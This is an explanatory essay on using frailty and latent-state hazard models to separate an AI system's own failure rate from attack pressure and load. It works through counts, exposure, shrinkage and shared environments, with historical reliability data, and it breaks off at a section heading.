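# Separating an AI system's own failure rate from attack and load with frailty and latent-state hazard models

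## What a failure rate is, and what counts as one unit of an AI system

Reliability engineers measure how often systems fail and look for the reasons. In *Chapter 1* of a handbook on software reliability, Lyu defines reliability, the field's central quantity, as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Some units are weaker than others from the start, and a frailty model represents this with an unobserved multiplier on each unit's failure rate that stays fixed over time. Outside stress also comes and goes, and a latent-state model represents this with an unobserved condition, such as calm or stressed, that changes over time and sets the current failure rate.

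Operators of AI systems face both problems at once. For example, a company that runs an AI assistant might receive 40 failure reports in October and 80 in November. A new model version may fail more often. Attackers may have found the service, or heavy server load may have caused timeouts. Perhaps twice as many people used the assistant, or the company made its "report a problem" button easier to find. The count is 80 in every case, but the sensible response ranges from withdrawing the new version to doing nothing.

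### From counts to rates

Counting failures requires first deciding what a failure is. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, count one whenever a run produces outputs that depart from the requirements, including a correct answer that comes too late. A failure is different from a fault, which is a defect in the program. One fault can cause thousands of failures or none.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. As Musa and Ackerman put it, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives counts of disengagements for self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode, which need not involve a crash. Waymo had 224 disengagements,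 about four times as many as Zoox's 58, but its cars had driven much further. Zoox's rate was about seven times higher, at 0.593 disengagements per 1,000 miles against Waymo's 0.083.

Miles are a suitable unit for measuring how much a car is used. For language models, Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists tasks, conversations, responses, tokens and hours of service, and warns that rates in different units are not interchangeable. Suppose an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) fails on 20 of every 1,000 tasks and makes 50 tool calls per task, which is 0.4 failures per 1,000 calls. If an update halves the number of calls to 25 per task and the agent still fails on 20 of every 1,000 tasks, its failure rate per call doubles to 0.8 per 1,000. Musa and Ackerman proposed building usage meters into products so that customers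 could report the reading with each failure. Providers that bill by the token already have such a meter, but public incident databases mostly lack figures for how much a system was used.

Some things can fail only once, such as an attempt at a task that ends with the first fatal error. Their failure rate at a given moment is the hazard: the probability per unit of time or use that failure happens now, given no failure so far. If T is the time of failure and Δt a short interval, the hazard z(t) satisfies

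z(t) Δt = P(t < T < t + Δt | T > t)

in the notation of Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*. A deployed service fails, restarts and fails again. The matching quantity for it is the intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of time or use, given the history. Where the history has no influence, the intensity is simply the slope of the curve of expected cumulative failures.

Observation usually stops before every unit has failed. A unit still working at that point is censored, meaning that its failure time is known only to be later than the end of observation. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) shows how to include censored units when estimating a failure rate. A unit that fails at time t contributes the probability density f(t), and a unit censored at time t contributes 1 − F(t), the probability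 of lasting at least that long. With a constant hazard λ, these terms become λe^(−λt) and e^(−λt), and the λ that makes the data most probable is the number of failures divided by the total time observed, survivors included. For example, if two agent runs fail after 3 and 5 hours and the operator stops two working runs at 6 hours, the estimate is 2/20, or 0.10 failures per hour. Leaving out the survivors would give 2/8, or 0.25 failures per hour.

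A record with no failures is also censored, and how strong it is as evidence depends on the amount of exposure. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) re-examine the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors led to massive overdoses. They roughly estimate that the machines had delivered about 50,000 treatments by 2 June 1985, the day before the first accident. With zero failures in 50,000 treatments, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the accident rate is 3 in 50,000. By January 1987 the number of treatments had about doubled and there had been six accidents, a rate of 6 in 100,000, which the earlier accident-free record had not ruled out.

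The basic model for recurring failures is the Poisson process. With a constant intensity λ, the count over an exposure E has mean λE, and its variance equals its mean. Schäbe and Braband list four conditions:

- The chance of an event in a short interval is proportional to the interval's length.
- Two events practically never fall together.
- The chance stays the same from one interval to the next.
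- Events in separate intervals are independent.

Software can have a failure rate even though a fixed program in a fixed state treats the same input the same way every time, because which inputs arrive, and when, is random. Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem by Grigelionis, which shows that the sum of many independent, rare sources of failure approaches a Poisson process even if the individual sources do not follow one. They extend the argument to programs with random number generators, which matters for language models because these usually pick their words partly at random.

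If the invented assistant handled 2 million requests in each month, the rise from 40 to 80 failures doubled its rate from 2 to 4 per 100,000. Under a Poisson process with an unchanged rate, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 11 (the square root of 120). The actual difference is 40, so chance is a poor explanation. If November brought 4 million requests, the rate stayed at 2 per 100,000 and the extra requests account for the extra failures. The case against chance assumes Poisson variance. Fluctuating pressure makes counts vary more than that, which is called overdispersion, and a jump from 40 to 80 is then less surprising.

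### An equation with room for both causes

A single equation can hold fixed weakness and changing stress together:

λᵢ(t) = Zᵢ × λ₀ × exp(β·xᵢ(t)) × s(t)

The left side is the failure intensity of unit i at time t, per unit of exposure. Multiplying it by the exposure gives the expected number of failures. The baseline rate λ₀ is the failure rate of an average unit under reference conditions. Zᵢ is the frailty, equal to 1 for the average unit and 2 for one that fails twice as often in the same circumstances. Statisticians often assume that it follows a gamma distribution. The term xᵢ(t) contains the measured stresses, such as server load, and β contains their effects. The last factor, s(t), is the unmeasured pressure, set to 1 at its reference level. In some models it switches between hidden states of low and high pressure. The factors have separate meanings only because the average Zᵢ and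 the reference level of s(t) are fixed at 1. Otherwise, doubling λ₀ and halving every Zᵢ would leave the intensity unchanged.

For the assistant, λ₀ is 2 failures per 100,000 requests, and November had 2 million requests. With these values, the equation gives 80 expected failures for a new version with a frailty of 2 in a calm month, and the same number for an average version in a month when s(t) is 2. It also gives about 80 for a version with a frailty of 1.5 under a measured load that multiplies failures by 1.2 and an unmeasured pressure that multiplies them by 1.1. The number of reported failures also depends on the share that someone notices and reports, which the equation leaves out. The equation assumes that the log catches all failures, or at least a steady share of them.

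Hong and colleagues published a similar equation in 2021. In theirs, stresses of several types (unfamiliar inputs, bad data, adversarial attacks) arrive at rates that depend on the environment, and each arrival causes a failure with a probability that depends on the system's internal properties. The overall intensity is the sum, over the types, of arrival rate times failure probability. This is more realistic in that a system can cope well with noisy data and badly with attacks, whereas a single Zᵢ makes a weak unit more vulnerable to every type of stress by the same proportion. But it needs more data, because someone has to record the arrivals by type, and Hong and colleagues left modelling the arrivals to later research.

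### What independence and stationarity mean here

The equation assumes that, given the frailties, the measured stresses and the path of s(t), failures in separate stretches of exposure are independent, and so are the failures of different units. The raw failures may look strongly dependent, since a burst of pressure raises every unit's rate together and a frail unit keeps failing. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, states the assumption precisely for repeated attempts at a task: given the task, the runs are independent and share one probability of success. The condition "given the task" matters when interpreting run data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Ruiqi Zhao cites, whereas independence predicted about 60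 per cent. Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce such agreement without any run influencing another.

Simple versions of the model also assume that frailty is unrelated to pressure and exposure. This assumption fails when attackers seek out weak deployments, or when customers move work away from a system that keeps failing. Contagion, where one failure makes further failures more likely, violates the conditional independence assumption. For example, an agent might store a wrong conclusion in its memory and use it again the next day.

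Stationarity means that the rules generating failures do not change over the period. These rules are the baseline rate, the frailties, the effects β, and the probabilities with which s(t) rises and falls. The failure rate itself can still vary widely, as long as periods of calm and pressure keep alternating by the same rules. One of the two things that break stationarity is a change to the system. Schäbe and Braband hold that a component usually counts as a different component after a bug fix. Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. An AI service with frequent updates therefore has rather short stationary periods.

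The other is a change in use. One of the Therac-25's faults took effect only when an operator typed one unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed some practice to type that fast. The hazard could therefore rise as operators became more skilled, with no change to the code.

### Version, deployment, account or task

A unit is the thing whose failures we count together. For hardware, the obvious unit is the individual machine. Each pump has its own bearings and wears at its own pace, so a thousand pumps are a thousand draws from the distribution of frailty. Copies of a program, as Lyu notes, are all vulnerable to the same software failure. His example is a military system in which one subsystem ran on three machines and needed only two of them working. This redundancy raised the subsystem's predicted hardware lifetime from 387 hours to about 50,000. But all three machines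 ran identical software, with a predicted 2.52 failures per hour, and another subsystem's software had the same rate. Lyu's mean time to failure for the whole system is 11.9 minutes, which is an hour divided by 5.04, the sum of the two subsystems' software failure rates with the three copies counted as one unit.

Copies of an AI model share their weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In this sense a model version is one unit with one frailty Zᵢ, even if a hundred million people use it. Their use lets us estimate that version's own failure rate very precisely, but it gives almost no information about how much frailty varies between versions, because one version is a single draw. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that it would be wrong to multiply their reliabilities as if they failed independently.

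Smaller units are available, and the choice changes what frailty means.

| Unit | Exposure | What frailty stands for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Requests or tokens from all users | Weaknesses in the shared weights | Very few units |
| Deployment | Requests or task-hours at one installation | Prompt, tools, permissions and data around the model | Each change of configuration may start a new unit |
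| Account | One user's conversations or requests | The user's habits and kind of work | Habits drift, and one attacker can hold many accounts |
| Task | Repeated runs of the same task | The task's difficulty | Results cover only the tasks someone chose to run |

The deployment is probably the most useful unit for an operator, because there are many deployments and they differ in ways the operator can do something about. Deployments of the same model share its weights, so they are not fully independent, and a natural way to handle this is to nest them within versions by multiplying a frailty for the version by another for the deployment. Accounts are also numerous, but an account's frailty mostly reflects how the account is used rather than a weakness of the system, since a user who asks harder questions will see more failures from the same software.

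When each task is a unit, frailty is the task's difficulty, and exposure can be the time a human would need to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant per minute of human task time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord abandoned this proposal in 2026, after later fits seemed to show the hazard falling as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao answers that the curve of success against task length cannot establish a falling hazard either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve.

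Getting the unit wrong also makes it look as if there is more evidence than there is. Xingyu Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 runs spread over 20 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the estimate of the average success rate would be about as precise as one from 40 independent runs.

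### Why an intrinsic rate needs stated conditions of use

Software engineers knew long before language models that a system's failure rate depends on how it is used. They describe that use with an operational profile, which lists the things users ask of a system and the relative frequency of each. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book and gives its first purpose as making tests as realistic as possible. His worked example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is a product that forwards phone calls. Processing a fax call received 85 of the 500 test cases, or 17 per cent, in line with the profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models.

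In its simplest form, the failure probability per request is found by multiplying each kind of request's share of the profile by the probability that it fails, then adding the results. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests to summarise a document and on 1 in 500 requests to browse the web. A user who sends 95 per cent summary requests and 5 per cent browsing requests sees about 20 failures per 100,000 requests. A user who sends 20 per cent summary requests and 80 per cent browsing requests sees about 162. Both figures come from the same model, and neither is more truly its own failure rate.

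Counting defects does not avoid this problem. Xingyu Zhao recalls a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each took effect about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing one fault that takes effect every five years lowers it by 0.2. A long good record under one profile may also be weak evidence of reliability under another. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, which Schäbe and Braband assume had worked without error in all 116 of that rocket's missions. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the greater horizontal acceleration crashed the software on both the primary and the back-up computer.

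If nobody attacks them, the best-defended system and the worst-defended one both have no successful attacks. An intrinsic failure rate can therefore only mean the rate under a stated reference level and mix of use, including hostile use. It can be stated as an intensity under a specified volume and type of attack, or as the probability that one attempt of a specified type succeeds, which is closer to the formula of Hong and colleagues.

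Researchers disagree somewhat about whether attacks belong in the profile. Xingyu Zhao treats security as a separate property that needs its own arguments, which a reliability claim cannot replace. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the operating conditions that a reliability claim must state. Their approach is the workable one for separating vulnerability from pressure, because a profile without attacks gives no reference level for measuring attack pressure. The drawback is that attackers look for the inputs that fail, whereas ordinary users draw their requests from something like a stable distribution. A fault that normal use would trigger once in 5,000 years can therefore cause a failure as soon as an attacker finds the input.

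## Frailty models for fixed differences in vulnerability

A frailty model estimates how much the fixed multipliers Zᵢ vary between units, and how far a unit's own record should change the estimate of its multiplier. The idea goes back to British munitions factories in the First World War, where officials wanted to know whether workers who had more accidents were more liable to them or just unlucky.

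### Accidents among shell workers

Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, considered three explanations for repeated accidents. Accidents might happen at random, one accident might change a worker's chance of having another, or workers might differ in their liability from the start. In the first case, the number of accidents per worker follows a Poisson distribution. One of their data sets covers five weeks of accidents among 647 women making six-inch shells.

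| Accidents | Women observed | Poisson prediction | Prediction with varying liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The Poisson distribution predicts too few women with no accidents, and only about 8 with three or more, when there were 26. The last column comes from a model in which each woman's accidents still follow a Poisson process, but the rate differs from woman to woman. Greenwood and Yule first tried a normal distribution for these rates and dropped it because a rate cannot be negative. They settled on the gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero. They admitted choosing it for convenience, since countless other skewed curves would also have met their requirements and no evidence favoured any of them.

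### The gamma-Poisson model

Suppose that an average unit would have m failures over the period of observation. A unit with frailty Z then expects Zm failures, and given Z, its count N is Poisson with mean and variance both equal to Zm. If Z has mean 1 and variance v across units, the counts satisfy

E(N) = m

Var(N) = E(Zm) + Var(Zm) = m + vm²

The term m is the ordinary Poisson variance, and vm² comes from the differences between units. Both lines hold for any frailty distribution with mean 1 and variance v. If the distribution is gamma, its density is proportional to z^(1/v − 1) e^(−z/v), and averaging the Poisson probabilities over it gives the negative binomial distribution:

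P(N = n) = [Γ(n + 1/v) / (n! Γ(1/v))] × (1 + vm)^(−1/v) × [vm / (1 + vm)]ⁿ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The simplest way to fit the model is to solve the variance equation for v, which gives (variance − mean) / mean². The shell workers averaged 0.465 accidents each, with a variance of 0.691, so v is about 1.04. The standard deviation of frailty was therefore about as large as its mean. Greenwood and Yule fitted the model to 14 sets of factory data and calculated, for each set, the probability that chance would produce a misfit at least as large as the one observed. These probabilities averaged 0.38. A correct model should average about 0.5, so the fit was reasonable but not perfect.

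Even a small v matters when counts are large, because of the squared term. With v = 0.1 and one expected failure per unit, the variance is 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from the Poisson variance of 1. With 100 expected failures per unit, the variance is 1,100, and the standard deviation is 33 instead of the Poisson value of 10.

A good negative binomial fit does not prove that the units differed from the start. Haight (2001), in *Accident Proneness*, notes that Irwin derived the same distribution in 1941 from contagion, where each accident makes the next more likely.

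### Estimating one unit's frailty

Once v is known, the model also gives an estimate for each unit. Bayes' rule multiplies the gamma density by the probability of the unit's record. For n failures, that probability is proportional to zⁿ e^(−zm), so the product is

z^(1/v − 1) e^(−z/v) × zⁿ e^(−zm) = z^(1/v + n − 1) e^(−z(1/v + m))

This is another gamma density, and its mean is

estimated frailty = (1/v + failures) / (1/v + expected failures)

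For example, if v = 2 and each deployment of an AI agent has one expected failure, a deployment with no failures gets an estimated frailty of 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and one with three failures gets 3.5/1.5 = 2.33. Dividing actual by expected failures would give 0 and 3. The formula moves both numbers towards the average of 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. This makes sense because deployments with three failures are a mixture of weak ones and unlucky ones, so their average frailty is below 3. A deployment with no failures after so little use is also very unlikely to be perfect.

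The estimate is a weighted average of the unit's own ratio and 1, with weight vm/(1 + vm) on the ratio, which is two thirds in the example. If deployments differ little, with v = 0.1, the weight falls to one eleventh, and three failures raise the estimate only to 1.18. If v is 2 and a deployment has 30 failures where the average one would have 10, its estimate is 2.90, because the ratio from a record that long is pulled only slightly toward 1. Short records also leave a lot of uncertainty, and the estimate of 2.33 has a standard deviation of 1.25.

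Small deployments tend to land at both the top and the bottom of a ranking by raw failure rate, because their rates vary most by chance. Shrinkage largely corrects for this, provided that frailty is unrelated to the amount of use.

### Why accident proneness lost its reputation

In the 1920s, researchers began to call a worker's individual accident rate "accident proneness". Haight describes a search of about thirty years for a test to measure it. Farmer and Chambers tried nine tests in 1926 and thirteen in 1929, and even a weighted combination predicted accidents poorly. The idea still appealed to politicians. A 1938 report to the US House of Representatives described a small group of definitely accident-prone drivers, and treated the problem as simply one of finding them and taking them off the road.

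Rare events always look concentrated over a short period, even if everyone is equally at risk. This weakens the popular argument for a group of accident-prone drivers, which was that a small percentage of drivers had a large percentage of the accidents. Haight quotes a 1956 reply by Moore, who noted that Great Britain had about 6 million licensed drivers in 1952 and that at most 200,000 of them were in an injury accident that year. About 3 per cent of drivers therefore had all the year's injury accidents, and in an average hour 25 drivers had all of that hour's.

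The gamma-Poisson model predicts how much of the concentration of accidents should last. The 26 shell workers with three or more accidents were 4 per cent of the women and had 28 per cent of the accidents. With v = 1.04, the formula for one unit's frailty predicts that they would have about 12 per cent of the accidents in the next five weeks. That is three times their share of the workforce, so in the model they are more liable to accidents than the average worker. But removing them would prevent far fewer accidents than their past share implies, and most of them would have had one accident or none in those five weeks.

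Adelstein's 1952 study, which Haight summarises, found similar results over a longer period. It followed railway shunters in South Africa for up to eleven years. Men who had the most accidents in their first year did not have a significantly different accident rate from the others over the next three years. Chance was enough to explain the injuries of the first five years, although there was some evidence of proneness among the men observed for five years and stronger evidence among the 122 observed for eleven years. Adelstein still judged that proneness had little practical importance compared with chance.

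Haight thinks that proneness probably exists but is too hard to measure to be useful, and considers the shell workers' accidents close enough to Poisson to be random. The second claim is hard to accept, because there were 26 women where the Poisson distribution predicts 8. More recent evidence also favours some real clustering. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists* cites a meta-analysis that found repeated injuries more often than chance predicts, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.40. Critics reply that many such studies did not properly account for differences in people's underlying risk, such as those due to their surroundings. The same objection applies to an AI deployment, whose high frailty may come from difficult work.

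### Why a group's failure rate falls when no unit improves

When each unit can fail only once, there is no excess of repeated failures to measure, and frailty shows up instead in how the whole group's failure rate changes over time. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, studied this effect in human populations and introduced the term "frailty". Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, collect the proofs.

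Let h(t) be the baseline hazard, which is the hazard of a unit with frailty 1, and let H(t) be the baseline hazard accumulated up to time t. A unit with frailty z has hazard z × h(t) and survives to time t with probability e^(−zH(t)). Averaging this probability over a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v gives the share of the group still working:

S(t) = (1 + vH(t))^(−1/v)

The hazard of the group is the rate at which this share shrinks, relative to its current size. That is the slope of −ln S(t). Since −ln S(t) = (1/v) ln(1 + vH(t)), and the slope of H(t) is h(t), the result is

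population hazard = h(t) / (1 + vH(t))

The fraction 1/(1 + vH(t)) is the average frailty of the survivors. The formula for one unit's frailty gives the same value when the unit has had no failures and H(t) were expected.

Suppose an operator retires each agent deployment at its first serious failure, the baseline is 0.1 failures a week, and v is 2. At week 10, H is 1 and the population hazard is 0.1/3 = 0.033. At week 20, H is 2 and the population hazard is 0.1/5 = 0.02. The failure rate has fallen by four fifths because the weaker deployments have already failed, although no deployment has improved. Vaupel and Missov show that units failing at a given moment have on average 1 + v times the frailty of the units at risk. The first deployments to fail therefore have an average frailty of 3, and those failing at week 20 have an average frailty of 0.6.

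This selection also distorts comparisons between model versions. Suppose a second version has twice the baseline hazard and the same v. Its population hazard is twice as high at the start but only 20 per cent higher by week 10, because the worse version has lost its weak deployments faster. If the versions also differ in v, the order can reverse. If one version has a baseline of 0.1 and v = 1, and the other has a baseline of 0.2 and v = 2, their population hazards are equal at week 5. At week 10 they are 0.05 and 0.04, so the version with twice the baseline hazard looks safer. An operator can avoid this error by comparing failure rates at the same early age, before selection has had much effect.

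The formula describes a cohort of units that start together. *Boundary inference for the Makeham term in mortality models* (2026) points out that death rates for a calendar period mix cohorts, so a gamma frailty curve that fits them does not by itself show how frailty varies within a single cohort. A monthly failure rate calculated across all deployments likewise mixes old and new ones.

The log's start date also matters. If the operator in the illustration starts recording at week 10, the log covers only the units that survived until then. Their frailty has a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 0.22, down from 1 and 2. *Shifting attention to old age* (2019) makes the same point about mortality studies that begin late in life. A falling hazard does not prove that units differ in frailty, since units that improve over time can produce the same curve.

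### Air conditioners on 17 aircraft

Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, re-examines Proschan's 1963 data on the air conditioners of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. Each system failed repeatedly and went back into service after repair. Proschan found no significant trend over time within individual aircraft. But when he pooled the times between failures from all the aircraft, the failure rate appeared to fall as time since the last failure increased. A test of the hypothesis that all aircraft shared one constant rate gave p = 0.007. Proschan concluded that each aircraft had a constant rate and that the rates differed.

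Lindqvist fitted a family of models that could include frailty, a time trend and an effect of the time since the last repair. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed failure times most probable. For an aircraft with N failures at times T₁ to T_N, and gamma frailty, the likelihood is

L = γ(T₁) × … × γ(T_N) × Γ(N + 1/v) / [v^(1/v) Γ(1/v) (1/v + Λ)^(N + 1/v)]

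Here γ(t) is the intensity for an aircraft with frailty 1, and Λ is its integral over the whole observation period. The parameter estimates maximise the product of the 17 aircraft's likelihoods. Unlike the simple variance formula, this method works when units are observed for different lengths of time and when measured stresses change.

The estimated frailty variance was about 0.11, so the standard deviation was about a third of the mean. Lindqvist also found a slight upward trend in the failure rate that Proschan had not (p = 0.022). Expected cumulative failures grew as time to the power 1.16, so the intensity rises by about 12 per cent when an aircraft's operating time doubles. The failure rate appeared to fall in the pooled data, even though the individual systems were, if anything, slowly wearing out.

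With v = 0.11, an aircraft's own record gets more weight than the fleet average only after about nine expected failures. An aircraft with 18 failures, where an average aircraft would have 12, gets a frailty estimate of 1.28, compared with a raw ratio of 1.5. Analysts could study fleets of AI deployments the same way if operators kept each deployment's failure times with its exposure.

A test for frailty checks whether its variance v is zero. *Shifting attention to old age* notes for mortality models that this value lies at the edge of the possible range, because a variance cannot be negative. As a result, the usual likelihood ratio test typically gives p-values about twice as large as they should be.

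### How the choice of distribution changes the answer

Because frailty can't be observed directly, Slimacek and Lindqvist (2016), in *Nonhomogeneous Poisson process with nonparametric frailty*, call the choice of its distribution a problematic part of these models. The gamma distribution is popular mainly because its formulas are simple, but it also has some theoretical support. Abbring and van den Berg (2007) proved that, for a large class of starting distributions, the frailty of the survivors approaches a gamma distribution as the accumulated hazard becomes very large. Few units are left by then, so the result gives little support for using the gamma distribution in a fleet where most units are still working.

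The inverse Gaussian and lognormal distributions are two common alternatives. The table repeats the illustrations with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 in each case. The last three columns give the frailty estimate for a unit with one expected failure.

| Frailty distribution | Population hazard, week 10 | Population hazard, week 20 | Estimate after 0 failures | After 3 failures | After 10 failures |
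|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 7.0 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 7.6 |
| Lognormal | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.48 | 2.02 | 7.7 |

The gamma distribution has more units with frailty close to zero than the other two, so its survivors look stronger and the population hazard falls further. The other two have heavier upper tails, so they apply less shrinkage to the frailty estimate of a unit with a very bad record. An operator looking for a few extremely vulnerable deployments might reasonably prefer one of them.

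Inverse Gaussian frailty also gives an exact formula for the population hazard, h(t)/√(1 + 2vH(t)), and maximum likelihood works much as it does for gamma frailty. The relative spread of frailty among survivors shrinks over time, whereas under gamma frailty it stays constant. Lognormal frailty has no such formula, so software has to average over the frailties numerically. The model is easy to extend, though, because the logarithm of each frailty is an ordinary normal random effect.

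Manton, Stallard and Vaupel (1986) tested how much these choices matter in practice in *Alternative Models for the Heterogeneity of Mortality Risks Among the Aged*. They used US Medicare records to follow 8 million men and 10 million women, aged 65 to 84 in 1968, for 11 years. They combined gamma and inverse Gaussian frailty with two baseline hazards, one rising exponentially with age (Gompertz) and one rising as a power of age (Weibull).

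| Squared relative spread of frailty at the starting age, men | Gamma | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz baseline | 0.211 | 0.443 |
| Weibull baseline | 0.091 | 0.122 |

Every combination of baseline and frailty distribution fitted significantly better than a model without frailty, so the conclusion that people differ was robust. Estimates of how much they differ varied widely, with the largest for men almost five times the smallest, and the data were not enough to choose between them. With a Weibull baseline, the chi-squared measure of misfit was 1,015 for gamma frailty and 1,019 for inverse Gaussian. By age 90 the two frailty distributions implied a similar relative spread, and the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between them. For lung cancer deaths among men, however, the fit depended heavily on the frailty distribution. With a Weibull baseline and a separate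 frailty variance for each cohort, the misfit was 249 for gamma and 744 for inverse Gaussian.

The positive stable distribution is a more extreme choice. With an index α between 0 and 1, the share of units surviving is e^(−H(t)^α). The distribution has no finite mean, so it can't be scaled to an average of 1, and in a model of repeated failures the expected count would be infinite. It is mainly used for single failures, where it turns one Weibull curve into another. Zhao applies this property to AI agents. If the accumulated hazard within each task grows as time to the power 1.2, the hazard rises as the agent works. Positive stable frailty with an index of 0.5 then produces a success curve with a power of 0.6, which looks like a falling hazard.

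Nonparametric methods estimate the shape of the frailty distribution from the data instead of assuming a named curve. One version places the units in a small number of groups and estimates each group's frailty and size. *Multiple repairable systems under dependent competing risks with nonparametric Frailty* (Almeida, Paixão and colleagues, 2020) uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which blends several component curves and estimates their number from the data. The paper fits the model by repeated random sampling to the failures of a fleet of cars under warranty. Such a mixture can reveal a separate cluster of weak units that a gamma curve would smooth over, but it needs many units with several failures each. Manton and colleagues decided against a discrete distribution because 11 yearly observations per cohort would have supported only a few groups.

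For an incident log with a few dozen deployments, it is sensible to fit both gamma and lognormal frailty models and compare the results. If the same deployments rank highest under both, the ranking is safe to use even when the estimates of v differ.

### Shared and nested frailty

Several units can also share a frailty, as can several causes of failure within one unit. In the model of Almeida and colleagues, each car has one multiplier for all its causes of failure, so a car with many failures of one component is expected to have more failures of the others too. Lindqvist describes a more flexible version with a separate frailty for each type of failure, so a unit can be prone to one type and resistant to another.

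A nested model of deployments within versions can take in accounts as a third layer:

frailty of an account = version frailty × deployment frailty × account frailty

If the version, deployment and account frailties are independent with mean 1 and variances v₁, v₂ and v₃, their product has variance (1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)(1 + v₃) − 1. Two accounts in the same deployment share the version and deployment frailties, so the covariance between their overall frailties is (1 + v₁)(1 + v₂) − 1. For accounts in different deployments of the same version, the covariance is v₁. For example, if the variances are 0.1 for versions, 0.5 for deployments and 1 for accounts, the total variance is 2.3, and the covariance is 0.65 within a deployment and 0.1 between deployments of the same version.

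These covariances make it possible to separate the layers. If failures are independent given the frailties, the covariance between two accounts' failure counts is the product of their expected counts and the covariance of their frailties. Accounts that fail together more often within a deployment than across deployments therefore suggest a weakness at the deployment level. A burst of attacks on one deployment would also raise its accounts' failures together, so this interpretation holds only if the model accounts for pressure separately.

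A product of gamma variables is not gamma, so the simple formulas no longer apply. Analysts often use lognormal frailties here because the logarithms of the three multipliers add. They fit the model by numerical approximation or Bayesian sampling. Shrinkage then works in layers, with the estimate for a new account starting at its deployment's level and the estimate for a new deployment starting at its version's level. Both estimates move away from these starting points as failures and exposure accumulate.

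The version layer is the hardest to estimate. Suppose an operator has run three versions and knows each one's frailty exactly. If log frailty is normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its variance still runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. With so few versions, it is better to estimate each version's failure rate separately and use the frailty distribution only for deployments and accounts.

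Frailty also depends on what the operator records. Lindqvist and Slimacek (2022), who study wind turbine failures, interpret a turbine's frailty as the effect of missing covariates, meaning measurable differences left out of the model. If an operator of AI agents starts recording which tools each deployment can use, part of the deployment frailty becomes a measured effect and v should fall. A large v therefore means that deployments differ for reasons not recorded in the log. The operator can look for those reasons by comparing the configurations of deployments with high and low frailty estimates.

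## Latent-state models for pressure that rises and falls

To account for a temporary rise in failures, such as one from a week-long wave of attacks, reliability engineers model the environment that the units share. A fixed frailty cannot represent such a rise.

### Units that share an environment

Engineers often calculate the reliability of a system as if its components failed independently. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986), in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, objected that a harsh environment makes all the components fail early. Their failures then go together even if no component affects another. In their model, each component has its own failure rate, and the environment multiplies all these rates by the same unknown factor. Given that factor, the components fail independently. If it follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v, the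 probability that two components with rates λ₁ and λ₂ both survive to time t is

(1 + v(λ₁ + λ₂)t)^(−1/v)

The formula has the same form as the survival curve under gamma frailty. The difference is that one multiplier now covers every unit in the same place, where before each unit had its own. A later letter, *On a generalization of a model by Lindley and Singpurwalla*, gives the correlation between the two lifetimes as one divided by the gamma distribution's shape parameter. With a mean of 1, that is simply v. (The correlation exists only for v below one half, because otherwise the lifetimes have no finite variance.)

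Back-ups are less useful when components share an environment. If failures are rare, the probability that two components both fail is about 1 + v times what it would be if they failed independently. Suppose a company runs two content filters, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given month, and v is 2. The chance that both fail that month would be 1 in 10,000 if the filters were independent, but it is about 3 in 10,000 if they share an environment.

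Currit and Singpurwalla describe the model as one for systems that operate in an environment different from the test bench, such as an AI agent that passes its tests in a sandbox and is then released to the public. But the factor in this model is constant. Singpurwalla and Youngren (1989), in *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments*, replaced it with a random process that changes over time. Singpurwalla (1995) reviewed such models in *Survival in Dynamic Environments* and pointed out that many of the older models with a constant environment are special cases of them. He also suggested monitoring the environment during life tests, which few testers had been doing.

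### A failure rate that switches between levels

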